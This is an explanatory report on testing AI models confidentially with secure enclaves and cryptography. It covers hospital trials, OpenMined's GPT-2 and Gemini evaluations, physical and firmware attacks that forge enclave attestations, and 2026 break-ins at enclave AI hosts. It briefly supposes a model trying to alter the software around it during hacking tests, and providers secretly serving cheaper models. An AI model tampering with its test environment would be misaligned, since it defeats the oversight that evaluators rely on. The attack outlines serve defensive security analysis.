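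The platform ran models this way at two institutions and passed an outside security audit under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The institutions did not have to remove identifying details from the records first. In that respect, the 2021 run resembled the hospital's problem more than either of the later language model trials did.

Microsoft names neither the two institutions nor the models they tested. UCSF both develops medical algorithms and holds patient records, so the two sides of a run may have been less separate than a hospital and its supplier. A 2021 white paper that Intel published with BeeKeeperAI lists three models the company had worked to validate. One measured the stability of a patient's circulation, one detected COVID-19, and one sorted patients with diabetic eye disease by the treatment they needed. The paper doesn't report their accuracy.

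The claims about savings have weaker support than the account of the procedure. In the Intel paper, BeeKeeperAI's co-founder MaryBeth Chalk says that validating a single model usually takes three to five years and costs $3 million to $5 million. She says the technology halves the time and almost halves the cost, which would save at least 18 months. Microsoft repeats a different BeeKeeperAI estimate, which puts the savings at up to 12 months and $1 million to $3 million. Chalk's figures cover validation and Microsoft's cover the whole route to market, which may explain the difference. Neither source compares projects that used the platform with projects that did not.

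Microsoft also says that even a malicious administrator could not get at the data or the algorithm. Neither account describes an attempt to do so, and Intel's paper carries a disclaimer that no product can be absolutely secure. Microsoft expected the product to go on sale in March 2022, but HealthTechZone (2023) reported the commercial release in May 2023.

A developer that can't see the records can't tell whether the hospital chose them fairly. CHAI's certification rules address this by requiring the hospital to attest that its records meet the developer's specification and forbidding it to withhold unfavourable data. Both sides must also declare conflicts of interest. If BeeKeeperAI does not enforce the rules on conflicts, CHAI can issue a warning, then suspend BeeKeeperAI's certification for three months, and finally withdraw it.

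The company that bears these penalties cannot see the records either, so it would struggle to notice if a hospital left some out. EscrowAI does keep a permanent log of every run, including the model and data versions, which should at least expose anyone who repeats a test until the score improves.

The declarations matter in one current project, in which the medical schools of Mount Sinai and Morehouse are using BeeKeeperAI's EscrowAI to assemble heart data for testing models of chronic heart failure. Mount Sinai's school is an investor in BeeKeeperAI, as disclosed in the CHAI listing. A May 2025 press release on Business Wire describes what the two schools can offer developers.

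CHAI also lists small and medium-sized language models as within EscrowAI's scope, so an assistant that drafts discharge summaries might fit. The 2021 runs provide little evidence of how well that would work. They used enclaves on ordinary processors, whereas a large language model needs AI chips. The clinical models also ran directly on the records, with no hospital prompt, tools or checker around them. The performance report went to the developer, which wanted evidence that its model worked on new patients, but a hospital testing its own assistant would want to receive the failed cases.

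### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute) ran the first of the language model trials in 2024. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model with public weights, as a stand-in for one of its own. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, as a stand-in for a confidential test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this left out the central goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

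The trial tested whether two cautious organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out without giving each other their private material. Each organisation ran its own server, which held its "secret" asset and a mock version of it. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. Before the machines could exchange anything, the organisations had to change their firewall rules and approve the connections.

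A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions and attached policies on how the code could use the assets and who would receive the output. Staff at both organisations read and approved the code. The enclave then received the model and the questions, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. A shared log let both organisations check every action.

Trask and colleagues timed the process at 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The other 96% or so was time taken by the people involved, even though they were all on the same call. The timing covers writing and approving the computation, but apparently not setting up the servers beforehand.

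Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and the dataset were in the enclave. This is consistent with the original timing, but it makes the computing sound much slower than it was.

Half an hour of approvals is no obstacle to an occasional test. But with the 200 hospitals each testing six model versions a year, every person the developer has to put on the calls would spend about 540 hours a year on them. A standard test program that both sides approve once and then reuse would remove most of that time. Private code with blacked-out sections would probably take longer to approve than the 2024 code, which was simple and which Anthropic could read in full.

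The trial provides almost no evidence about computing at a realistic scale. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and five questions are too few to measure any model's abilities (the report gives no score). Trask and colleagues say that the enclave slows the chip by less than 5%, but they took this figure from elsewhere and did not measure it in the trial. Participants also complained that the process showed them too much technical detail, and wanted something like the padlock that a web browser displays for a secure connection.

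Beers and Toner argue that larger models will require significant engineering but that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed". Trask and colleagues, who ran the trial, were less confident and still listed research problems, including how to hide a model's structure and whether the timing of messages between many chips could reveal secrets about it. Their reading is safer. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support of its software.

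### Secret questions for Gemini

By August 2026, OpenMined's software was protecting assets that their owners actually wanted to keep private. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026 to develop independent audits of AI companies, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model.

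Google kept the model's weights and the code that runs them secret. Customers could already observe the model's behaviour, because Google had been selling access to it for about a year. The model was the cheapest and fastest in its family at release, so Google was not risking its most valuable weights.

AVERI used questions owned by MLCommons, the consortium behind MedPerf and the AILuminate safety benchmark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI's prompts came from a separate reserve that no model had ever processed. They were designed to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, as well as hate speech and content about self-harm. Singapore's institute wrote its own prompts, focusing on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

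The trials ran on a single machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip, both in their protected modes. The parties used the seven-step procedure for checking the enclave, uploading their assets and approving the code. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined, the enclave kept Google from seeing either the prompts or the answers. MLCommons still had to trust AVERI with its prompts, as it would have trusted any human intermediary.

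Outsiders learned nothing about how safe Gemini was. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* summarises the pilot report that Carly Tryens wrote for AVERI. By this account, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and nobody published a score. One possible reason for not publishing a score is that MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing any results except those of the official test. The participants don't give this reason, and MLCommons, as a partner in the trial, could presumably have made an exception.

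The joint technical report by Trask and colleagues also leaves out the number of prompts, the running time and any count of failed runs. Its figure for the slowdown, again less than 5%, comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia. The trials therefore show that the method can work with a real commercial model and real secret questions, but not how fast or reliable it is, or what it costs.

Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, ahead of computing. This fits the 2024 timings, but Trask and colleagues don't say how long the agreements took, which anyone planning a similar test would need to know more than the chip's speed.

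Nearly everything known about the trials comes from the organisations that took part. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. Google was an early funder of OpenMined's software. No outside team has repeated the test, though none of this suggests that the reports are wrong.

### How far the evaluators still had to trust Google

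An enclave is supposed to protect its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not work together against them. The Gemini trials were meant to keep the test questions from Google, the model's developer, but Google was also the cloud company and ran the building, the machine and the cloud service.

AVERI could not rule out a leak by reading all the code, because the serving code was hidden. It also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because outsiders cannot reproduce the builds. Google publishes the fingerprints that users should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But Google's own services also checked and signed the attestation, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge.

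Isaac and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, state without qualification that Google "cannot see" the evaluator's prompts. The design is meant to ensure this, but AVERI had to take part of it on trust.

The arrangement still protected AVERI much better than a promise not to keep logs. A stray log inside the enclave should become unreadable when the machine shuts down and its keys disappear. Google would probably have had to deliberately tamper with its own system to get the questions, risking a serious scandal if anyone found out. Trask and colleagues are particularly concerned about test questions entering training data by accident, and the trial seems to have protected well against that.

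Taking part was also easier for Google than it would be for other developers, because its weights went into an enclave in its own cloud. The 2024 trial used a cloud that belonged to neither the developer nor the evaluator, but it tested a public model. No published trial has placed a developer's secret language model in an enclave on someone else's cloud for an outsider to test.

Model size is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one 80-gigabyte chip, but a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would need at least 25 such chips just to store them. Trask and colleagues name clusters of this kind as their next milestone.

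They also speculate that enclaves could help with tests of dangerous skills such as hacking. They suggest that if a model tried to alter the software around it, the fingerprint would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. This seems optimistic, because the fingerprints are taken at start-up, so catching a later change would require measuring the software again during the test.

### What a trial of the hospital's assistant would add

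Some of the missing parts look fairly easy to add. A language model receives system prompts and patients' notes as text, just as it receives questions, so an evaluator who can send secret questions into an enclave can also send a secret prompt and secret notes. The hospital's checker could run as part of the grading code.

The assistant's tools are harder to test in an enclave. If the assistant looks up old test results in a live database, it has to send requests to the hospital's systems, and an enclave is safest when it sends out almost nothing. The hospital could put a copy of the database inside, but then it would have to make sure the copy matched the original. The technical report on the Gemini trials describes prompts going in and answers coming out, but doesn't describe any tools, deployer's instructions or user records.

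A US government agreement may bring such a test closer. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced in March that the agency's AI centre would work with OpenMined on testing AI when the data, the model or the questions must stay confidential. The two plan to use PySyft for evaluations that meet the security needs of both AI developers and data owners. NIST says that researchers increasingly want tests to predict how AI will perform in real use, but that real or sensitive data for such tests is hard to get. It wants the work to inform voluntary standards and advice for organisations that adopt AI, for example on measuring whether a system makes their workers more productive.

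The announcement names no model, dataset or deployer, and gives no date for a first test. CAISI was not a partner in the Gemini trials five months later, and the partners' reports on those trials mention no results from the agreement. ABC News reported that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders may not hear soon about any test it has run since then.

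## Cryptography in place of trusted hardware

In the Gemini trial, AVERI had to trust Google, which owned the model, the data centre and the services that verified the enclave. Advocates of cryptography would rather not depend on any chip maker or cloud operator. An enclave has to decrypt the notes before a model can process them, so a hardware failure exposes them. In *Trustworthy AI Inference Systems*, Cammarota, Schunter and colleagues (2020) consider enclaves sufficient for some uses but not in general, even though several of them worked at Intel, which makes enclaves.

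With cryptographic methods, no machine has to hold both sides' material in readable form. A thief would have to break a cipher that mathematicians have studied in public for decades, or find a fault in software that anyone can inspect.

The same researchers acknowledge that enclaves are several orders of magnitude faster. They also point out that a developer who rents the machine for its side of the computation still needs an enclave to hide the weights from the cloud company, so only a developer with its own servers can avoid trusted hardware altogether.

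### Adding numbers without seeing them

Secure multi-party computation often starts by splitting each secret into random *shares*. Suppose hospital A has 37 missed allergies, hospital B has 25, and they want to know the total. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum.

Hospital A picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 812, and works out what it must add to reach 37, counting only the last three digits of the sum. The answer is 225, because 812 + 225 = 1,037. It keeps 812 and sends 225 to hospital B. Hospital B splits its 25 into 467 and 558 in the same way, keeps 558, and sends 467 to hospital A.

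| | Secret | Share at hospital A | Share at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 37 | 812 | 225 |
| B's count | 25 | 467 | 558 |
| Sum | 62 | 279 | 783 |

Each hospital adds the shares it holds, and they then exchange the two sums. 279 + 783 = 1,062, so the total is 62.

Hospital B cannot learn anything about A's count from the 225 it received. If A's count had been 0, a random pick of 775 would have produced the same share, and if it had been 500, a pick of 275 would have. Every count has exactly one pick that leads to 225, and all the picks were equally likely. B can learn something from the total, however, by subtracting its own 25 from 62. The method hides everything except the agreed result and whatever a party can work out from it.

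Multiplication is harder. To multiply the two secrets, the hospitals would need products such as 812 × 558, in which each of them holds one factor. The usual solution is to prepare shares of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c* beforehand. To multiply *x* by *y*, the parties reveal *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, which look random because neither party knows *a* or *b*. Then

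*xy* = *de* + *db* + *ea* + *c*,

and each party can calculate its share of the right-hand side alone. But every multiplication uses up fresh random numbers and requires an exchange of messages. A model with seven billion weights performs roughly seven billion multiplications for each *token* (a word or word fragment) it processes.

Systems can do these multiplications in large batches, which makes them manageable. The *non-linear* steps, which involve more than adding and multiplying, are harder to manage. Even checking whether a secret number is above zero takes a special procedure, since nobody can tell from 812 or 225 alone how large 37 is. Running a language model takes many such comparisons, as well as exponentials and divisions to calculate how much attention each earlier word gets. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) measured an earlier system, Sigma, on BERT-base, a small language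 model. The non-linear steps and the accompanying rounding took 56% of the running time.

### Computing on encrypted notes and proving a result

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, a developer might have a model with only two weights, 3 and 5, and a hospital might have two secret numbers, 2 and 4. The hospital encrypts its numbers and sends them to the developer, who multiplies them by the weights and adds the products. The developer gets an encrypted 26, which only the hospital can decrypt.

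The developer learns neither the notes nor the answer. The weights stay on its servers, but the hospital could still learn the first weight by sending 1 and 0 as its inputs instead. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as public and protects only the prompt.

The encryption scheme used for most of this work can only add and multiply, so engineers replace the non-linear steps with polynomials that approximate them over a limited range. Each multiplication also reduces how many more the encrypted data can undergo, so the computer eventually has to refresh it with a slow procedure called *bootstrapping*. Fan and colleagues compared the ranges of values that arise from two collections of general English text and found them broadly similar, but they warn that some inputs could still fall outside. A hospital should therefore check the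 approximations on clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and numbers.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines a *zero-knowledge proof* as a way for one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, someone proves to a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. The friend hides the balls, secretly chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colours will always answer correctly, while someone guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Repeated correct answers therefore convince the friend that the colours differ, without revealing which ball is which colour.

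For a language model, the statement is that specific hidden weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. The developer sees the prompt because it runs the model, so this method does not hide the hospital's notes from the developer.

| Method | Hides the notes from the developer | Hides the weights from the hospital | Shows that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes | Yes, if the weights are also split into shares | Not in the fastest versions, which assume that everyone follows the rules |
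| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | They stay with the developer, but answers may reveal something about them | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | Yes |

### Chest X-rays tested under encryption

*Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* describes the kind of test the hospital and the developer would need, but with a far simpler model. The model had seven million weights and screened chest X-rays for 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The researchers ran it on 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India, once normally and once with CrypTFlow2, a program for two-party computation.

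Accuracy here means the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random one without it. The average was 0.89 on the American images and 0.90 on the Indian ones, with or without encryption. The largest difference for any single finding was for enlarged hearts on the American images, where the model scored 0.88 without encryption and 0.90 with it, which is well within the margin of error.

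Each image took 15 minutes instead of 0.3 seconds, and the two machines exchanged 60 gigabytes to process each 0.3-megabyte image. Processing all 1,149 images one after another would have taken 12 days and about 69 terabytes of traffic. The researchers suggest running many images in parallel on rented machines, and argue that a slow test could still take less time than the weeks or months of legal negotiation it replaces. They did not measure the savings from avoiding that negotiation.

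The vendor and the hospital in this study were both virtual machines, connected at three gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, sending the data for one image would take 80 minutes. The study shows that encryption need not harm accuracy, but it did not test whether two real organisations could set this up.

### TRUCE compares three ways to keep a test private

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) compared cryptography directly with the alternatives. TRUCE is an open-source platform for testing models on secret questions. The team ran four models on one trusted machine, as an intermediary would, then in an enclave, and then with EzPC, the software family that includes CrypTFlow2.

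The enclave added 1% to 18% to the running time, while EzPC multiplied it by about 230 to 1,460. EzPC took 0.33 seconds per image for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and 1.3 seconds per sentence for BERT-Base, which has 110 million. It took just over 12 seconds per sample for Llama-2-7B and the Hindi model Airavata, which each have about seven billion weights.

The Llama test had 5,153 passages. At the measured speeds, it would take four and a half minutes on the trusted machine and more than 17 hours with EzPC, which would also send 199 terabytes between the two sides. TRUCE's machines had a 24-gigabit connection; at one gigabit per second, the transfer alone would take 18 days. Rajore and colleagues call this overhead "tractable", which seems fair for a single important test of a small language model, but it is still prohibitive for a hospital that wants to retest its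 assistant with every new version.

### The fastest encrypted language models so far

Multi-party computation has improved only modestly since then. FuseFSS, by Ma and colleagues, runs Llama-3.1-8B on 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds, compared with 12.5 for Sigma, which TRUCE used. It also needs 160 gigabytes of single-use random key material. FuseFSS assumes that an outside dealer supplies this material and that the two computing servers don't conspire with each other. If the dealer conspired with one of the servers, they could recover the secrets.

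Homomorphic encryption has sped up more. In 2025, one system took 295 seconds to read 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and 134 seconds on eight newer B200 chips. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds, but used only one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. It also cites a hand-tuned system that takes 20 seconds on the same eight cards.

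| System | Method | Model | Input | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTFlow2 (2021) | Multi-party | Image model, 7 million weights | 1 X-ray | 15 minutes | 2 ordinary virtual machines |
| EzPC (2024) | Multi-party | Llama-2-7B | 100 tokens | 12.3 seconds | 2 H100 chips |
| FuseFSS (2026) | Multi-party | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 tokens | 10.6 seconds, plus key preparation | 2 RTX PRO 6000 cards |
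| TurboFHE (2026) | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 21.6 seconds | 8 RTX PRO 6000 cards |

All the language model times are for reading a short text, and 128 tokens is about 100 words. Writing takes much longer because the model has to run again for every token. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, used eight RTX 4090 cards to process a prompt of 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 were encrypted. Reading the prompt took 85 seconds, and each token of the answer took 33 seconds. At that rate, writing a 300-token discharge summary would take 2 hours and 45 minutes, and writing 1,000 of them would occupy the cards for almost four months.

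Secure computation is more realistic for small models. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) reports two-party computation that takes about 10 milliseconds and one megabyte per prediction in large batches, and is as accurate as the unencrypted model. A hospital could perhaps test a small allergy checker this way. FuseFSS processes 512 tokens with BERT-base in 5.3 seconds, so 1,000 patient files of about 5,000 tokens each would take 15 hours but would generate about 63 terabytes of traffic.

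The hospital can't start such a test by itself. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check hosted models, notes that every cryptographic method of this kind requires the provider to run the protocol.

### Proofs have reached much larger models

Proof systems have advanced faster than encrypted computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve could handle Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 while keeping the weights hidden. It also explains that by default each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one after a passage of 1,024 tokens.

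Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including how the model chose each token. For Qwen2.5-32B and 4,096 tokens, this takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics card and costs about 6.4 cents. A thousand such proofs would take about 26 hours and cost $64, which a hospital could easily afford. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a private model's weights. Twenty hospitals testing 1,000 discharges each would produce that many.

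The proofs from these systems also cover a slightly different model from the one that customers use. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary from machine to machine. Sable and FlashProve convert the model to whole numbers so that every step has one correct answer. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86% of the time, and its versions of two newer Qwen models score within two percentage points of the originals on standard exams. A hospital would still have to use the converted model in its product for the proof to cover the output that patients receive.

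*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion by leaving the live model unchanged and checking random parts of its calculation afterwards, with an allowance for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. To catch a provider that skips a tenth, the system has to check more than six times as many samples. So far, Song has completed full proofs only for much smaller models than FlashProve's.

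Some checks need even less computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes one that adds about 1% to the running time of a model with 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes another that takes milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the weights, so it is a poor choice for a secret model.

### What cryptography leaves open

The fast multi-party systems reveal the model's structure, such as the number and size of its layers, because both sides have to run the same steps. Cammarota and colleagues describe hiding it by having the parties evaluate a general-purpose circuit that could represent any model up to a given size, but they consider this too much computation for large models. Homomorphic encryption hides the structure better because only the developer runs the model. A zero-knowledge proof can hide some of the structure, but *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning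 models using zkSNARKs* (2024) says its proofs still reveal the general type of model.

No cryptographic method stops the released result from leaking information, as hospital B's subtraction shows.

A developer could also supply a better model for the test than the one it sells. Multi-party computation doesn't prevent this, because it hides the weights from the people who might want to check them. Even the slower protocols that catch participants who break the rules let each side choose its own input.

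The developer can publish a *commitment*, a digital fingerprint of the model's weights that outsiders cannot turn back into the weights. The commitment alone shows only that the developer had settled on some model by a certain date. A proof can show that some set of weights produced the test answers. If it also shows that those weights match the commitment, the hospital knows which model it tested.

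The hospital then needs the same assurance about the live product. *Verifiable evaluations* proposes a second proof with each answer, showing that the answer came from weights with the same code. Qu, Sun and colleagues designed the proofs in *zkGPT* for this situation, in which a provider may save money by secretly serving a smaller model. To keep the cost down, the hospital could ask for proofs on a random selection of live requests, as long as the developer could not predict which ones.

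The developer has to prepare a commitment only once per version for it to work with such proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured preparation times of 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model it tested, which had 13 billion weights.

The hospital could also publish a commitment to its dataset. Like MedPerf's fingerprints, the commitment would reveal only later changes to the data, not whether the hospital had chosen the records unfairly.

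A commitment to the weights alone would also fail to reveal changes elsewhere in the developer's service. Song's commitment covers hidden instructions, number formats and the rule for choosing each word, so a provider could not change these unnoticed. It does not cover separate classifiers, which would need their own commitments. The filter that blocked Imperial's clinical notes might well have been such a classifier. If so, every proof about the language model could have been valid even though the hospital received no summary.

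## Whether the sealed environment can be trusted

Cryptography is still too slow to test a large language model on thousands of long patient records. If the hospital and the developer both insist on secrecy, they will probably have to use an enclave, and experts disagree about how much they could rely on it. Trask and colleagues, many of whom took part in the Gemini trials, argue that an enclave could be broken only if the cloud operator and the chip maker colluded, and that users who consider this unlikely can be very confident that nobody sees their data.

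Critics doubt that two companies would have to collude to break into the sealed environment. In 2025, researchers defeated Intel's and AMD's enclaves with cheap hardware and no help from either manufacturer. In 2026, attackers broke into two companies that sell enclave-protected AI through faulty software and careless settings. In the Gemini trials, Google had so many roles that it would have needed less outside help than the collusion argument implies.

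### Physical attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap and TEE.fail came from a team centred on Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Together, the attacks targeted Intel's enclave technologies, SGX and TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP.

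| Attack | Enclaves affected | Server memory | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 (older) | The ability to read and change memory that SGX protects |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 (older) | Keys for forging attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 (current) | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD enclave |

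The equipment for these attacks was cheap. KU Leuven says its device cost less than 50 euros, and Phala, a company that hosts AI models in enclaves, puts the cost of WireTap's equipment at under $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they watched server memory in this way for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail takes three minutes, but the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

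*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice. As long as the key stays the same, these chips scramble the same data at the same address into the same text. Suppose a memory location only ever holds "yes" or "no". An observer can't unscramble the text but can tell when an answer repeats, and after learning one answer can recognise it each time it returns. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the scrambling with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this in the server version to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, far too little for a large language model.

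For joint testing, the most serious result is that attestations can be forged. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update and still counted as fully trusted. With that key, they could sign a report for a computer that had no protection. They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without protection. A hospital that received such reports would find every fingerprint correct and send its patients' notes to an unprotected server.

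The manufacturers do not regard this as a fault they have to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). It also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. Phala responded to WireTap by abandoning SGX for Intel's TDX and Nvidia's protected mode, but the TEE.fail attack undermines the attestation of both.

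*TEE Anchor* agrees that tightly guarded sites, such as a large cloud company's data centre, resist physical attacks better. But a forger can buy one server, extract its key at home, and use the key to make any other computer look like a genuine enclave, all without entering the data centre. The site's guards therefore protect the hospital only if it can confirm that its own enclave is inside the building.

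Guards also don't protect against the cloud company itself, which an enclave is supposed to keep out. Chuang and colleagues criticise the fact that manufacturers design server enclaves on the assumption that the operator provides physical security, while many customers use them so that they won't have to trust the operator.

The mismatch matters even more when a model is dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on securing model weights, which recommends enclaves for models whose theft would do the most harm and requires those enclaves to protect against physical attack. Intel and AMD do not promise that protection, so a developer following RAND's advice would have to add its own defences.

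### Can an operator read the memory?

Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even if it physically inspected the memory, because no software can read the encryption keys. The two sources they cite for this, from 2020 and 2023, predate the attacks.

Their statement is wrong about an operator who controls the operating system and watches the memory while the machine is running, though it may still be right about one who removes the memory and examines it. In TEE.fail, researchers worked out other secrets from repeated patterns in the encrypted data, without needing to read the memory-encryption key. The attack works against Intel's TDX, which protected the main processor in the Gemini trials.

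A large cloud company seems unlikely to tamper with its own servers in this way, but if the hospital counts on that, it is relying on the company's honesty and internal controls, as it does under an ordinary contract.

The AI chip's own memory is protected differently. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Nvidia's protected mode controls who can read this memory but leaves the weights in it unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would slow the model too much. The memory is in the same package as the chip, so it should be much harder to tap than a plug-in module. Still, anyone who got past the access controls could read the weights.

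Another attack uses only software, so nobody has to open the server. Shen and Qin (2026) used it in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attacker needs full control of the server and its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. A cloud operator normally has that control, and enclaves are supposed to be safe even from someone who has it.

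AMD's design is meant to prevent a machine with old, faulty firmware from passing as an updated one. Trask and colleagues rely on this when they say that a machine cannot misreport the version of its lowest software layers. On Milan, the oldest generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP, Shen and Qin could forge a valid report for any version, so requiring the latest version would not have helped. AMD acknowledged the first part of the attack, which the researchers reported in January 2026, and published a security notice. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and a hospital can avoid it by refusing attestations from those chips. The Gemini trials used an Intel processor.

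### Break-ins at NEAR AI and Phala

Attackers broke into enclave companies in November 2026 without needing any of these techniques. NEAR AI runs models with public weights inside enclaves and advertises that customers can verify its privacy protection. In its incident report, NEAR AI (2026) says that someone exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models, to take control of one server. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode.

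The intruder also reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. They took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older service that ran outside the enclaves. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored private chats or uploaded files. It fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced its credentials.

The hardware had encrypted the memory and correctly identified the software, as designed, but the software had a security flaw. NEAR AI acknowledges that an enclave protects data from the operator and the host machine but not from a flaw in the program inside. Miller adds that the vulnerable function should have required an administrator password, which NEAR AI had never set. A second fault, in NEAR AI's own software, let an outsider's request reach the function.

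The Phala server that attackers breached was not using its enclave protection. According to Miller, it was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attackers also got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave. The canary study had exposed the theft. In the largest break-in it found, the attacker seems to have copied requests as they arrived, before any model ran, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Those copies would have been useless if customers had encrypted their requests so that only a working enclave could read them.

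Phala, one of the three hosts that OpenRouter dropped, relies on enclaves. Companies that do so handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one in three is a larger share than their traffic would suggest, but one company is too few to show that such hosts are less safe than others. Miller also argues that proper use of the enclave should have stopped this theft.

It was also Phala's second incident of the year. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw, found in June, that an attacker used to change some customers' confidential machines by adding a start-up script. The script may have read passwords and other secrets after the machines had decrypted them.

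### What volunteer auditors caught and missed

Volunteers had already noticed some of the weaknesses. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that checks enclave providers every day, gave Phala its lowest rating in May 2026. All the models that Phala hosted itself ran on a developer version of the operating system that let the operator log in. The volunteers pointed out that switching to the production version would close this route. This may not have been the bypass that exposed the server in November, but a company that had acted on the warning would probably have looked for similar mistakes.

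The registry gave NEAR AI a higher rating, partly because the company publicly recorded changes to its software. The registry also once found NEAR AI answering with a different model from the one requested. Public records and outside checks are useful safeguards, but published software can still have faults.

A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, came close to preventing that break-in. Miller reports that teemoon reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September it noted that only one other program stood between those functions and outside requests. It missed the flaw in that program and did not realise that one of the functions could run an attacker's code.

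Reviewers made a worse mistake with Venice, a company that resells access to other providers' models. Venice advertises encryption from the user to the enclave, but its server could replace the key that protects the answers, so anyone who controlled the server could have read them. Volunteers reviewed the relevant code four times between March and November without noticing the flaw, and Miller did one of those reviews.

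Miller knows of only one professional audit for this group of providers. zkSecurity carried it out in 2025 on software that both Phala and NEAR AI use, and compared the developer and production versions of the software's operating system. But a company could still run the wrong version a year after the audit.

Attestations are also useful only if customers check them properly. Phala found that its website had been displaying attestations from AI chips without verifying Nvidia's certificates. It rated the fault as minor and corrected it. A hospital that relied on the display would have wrongly believed that someone had checked the chip.

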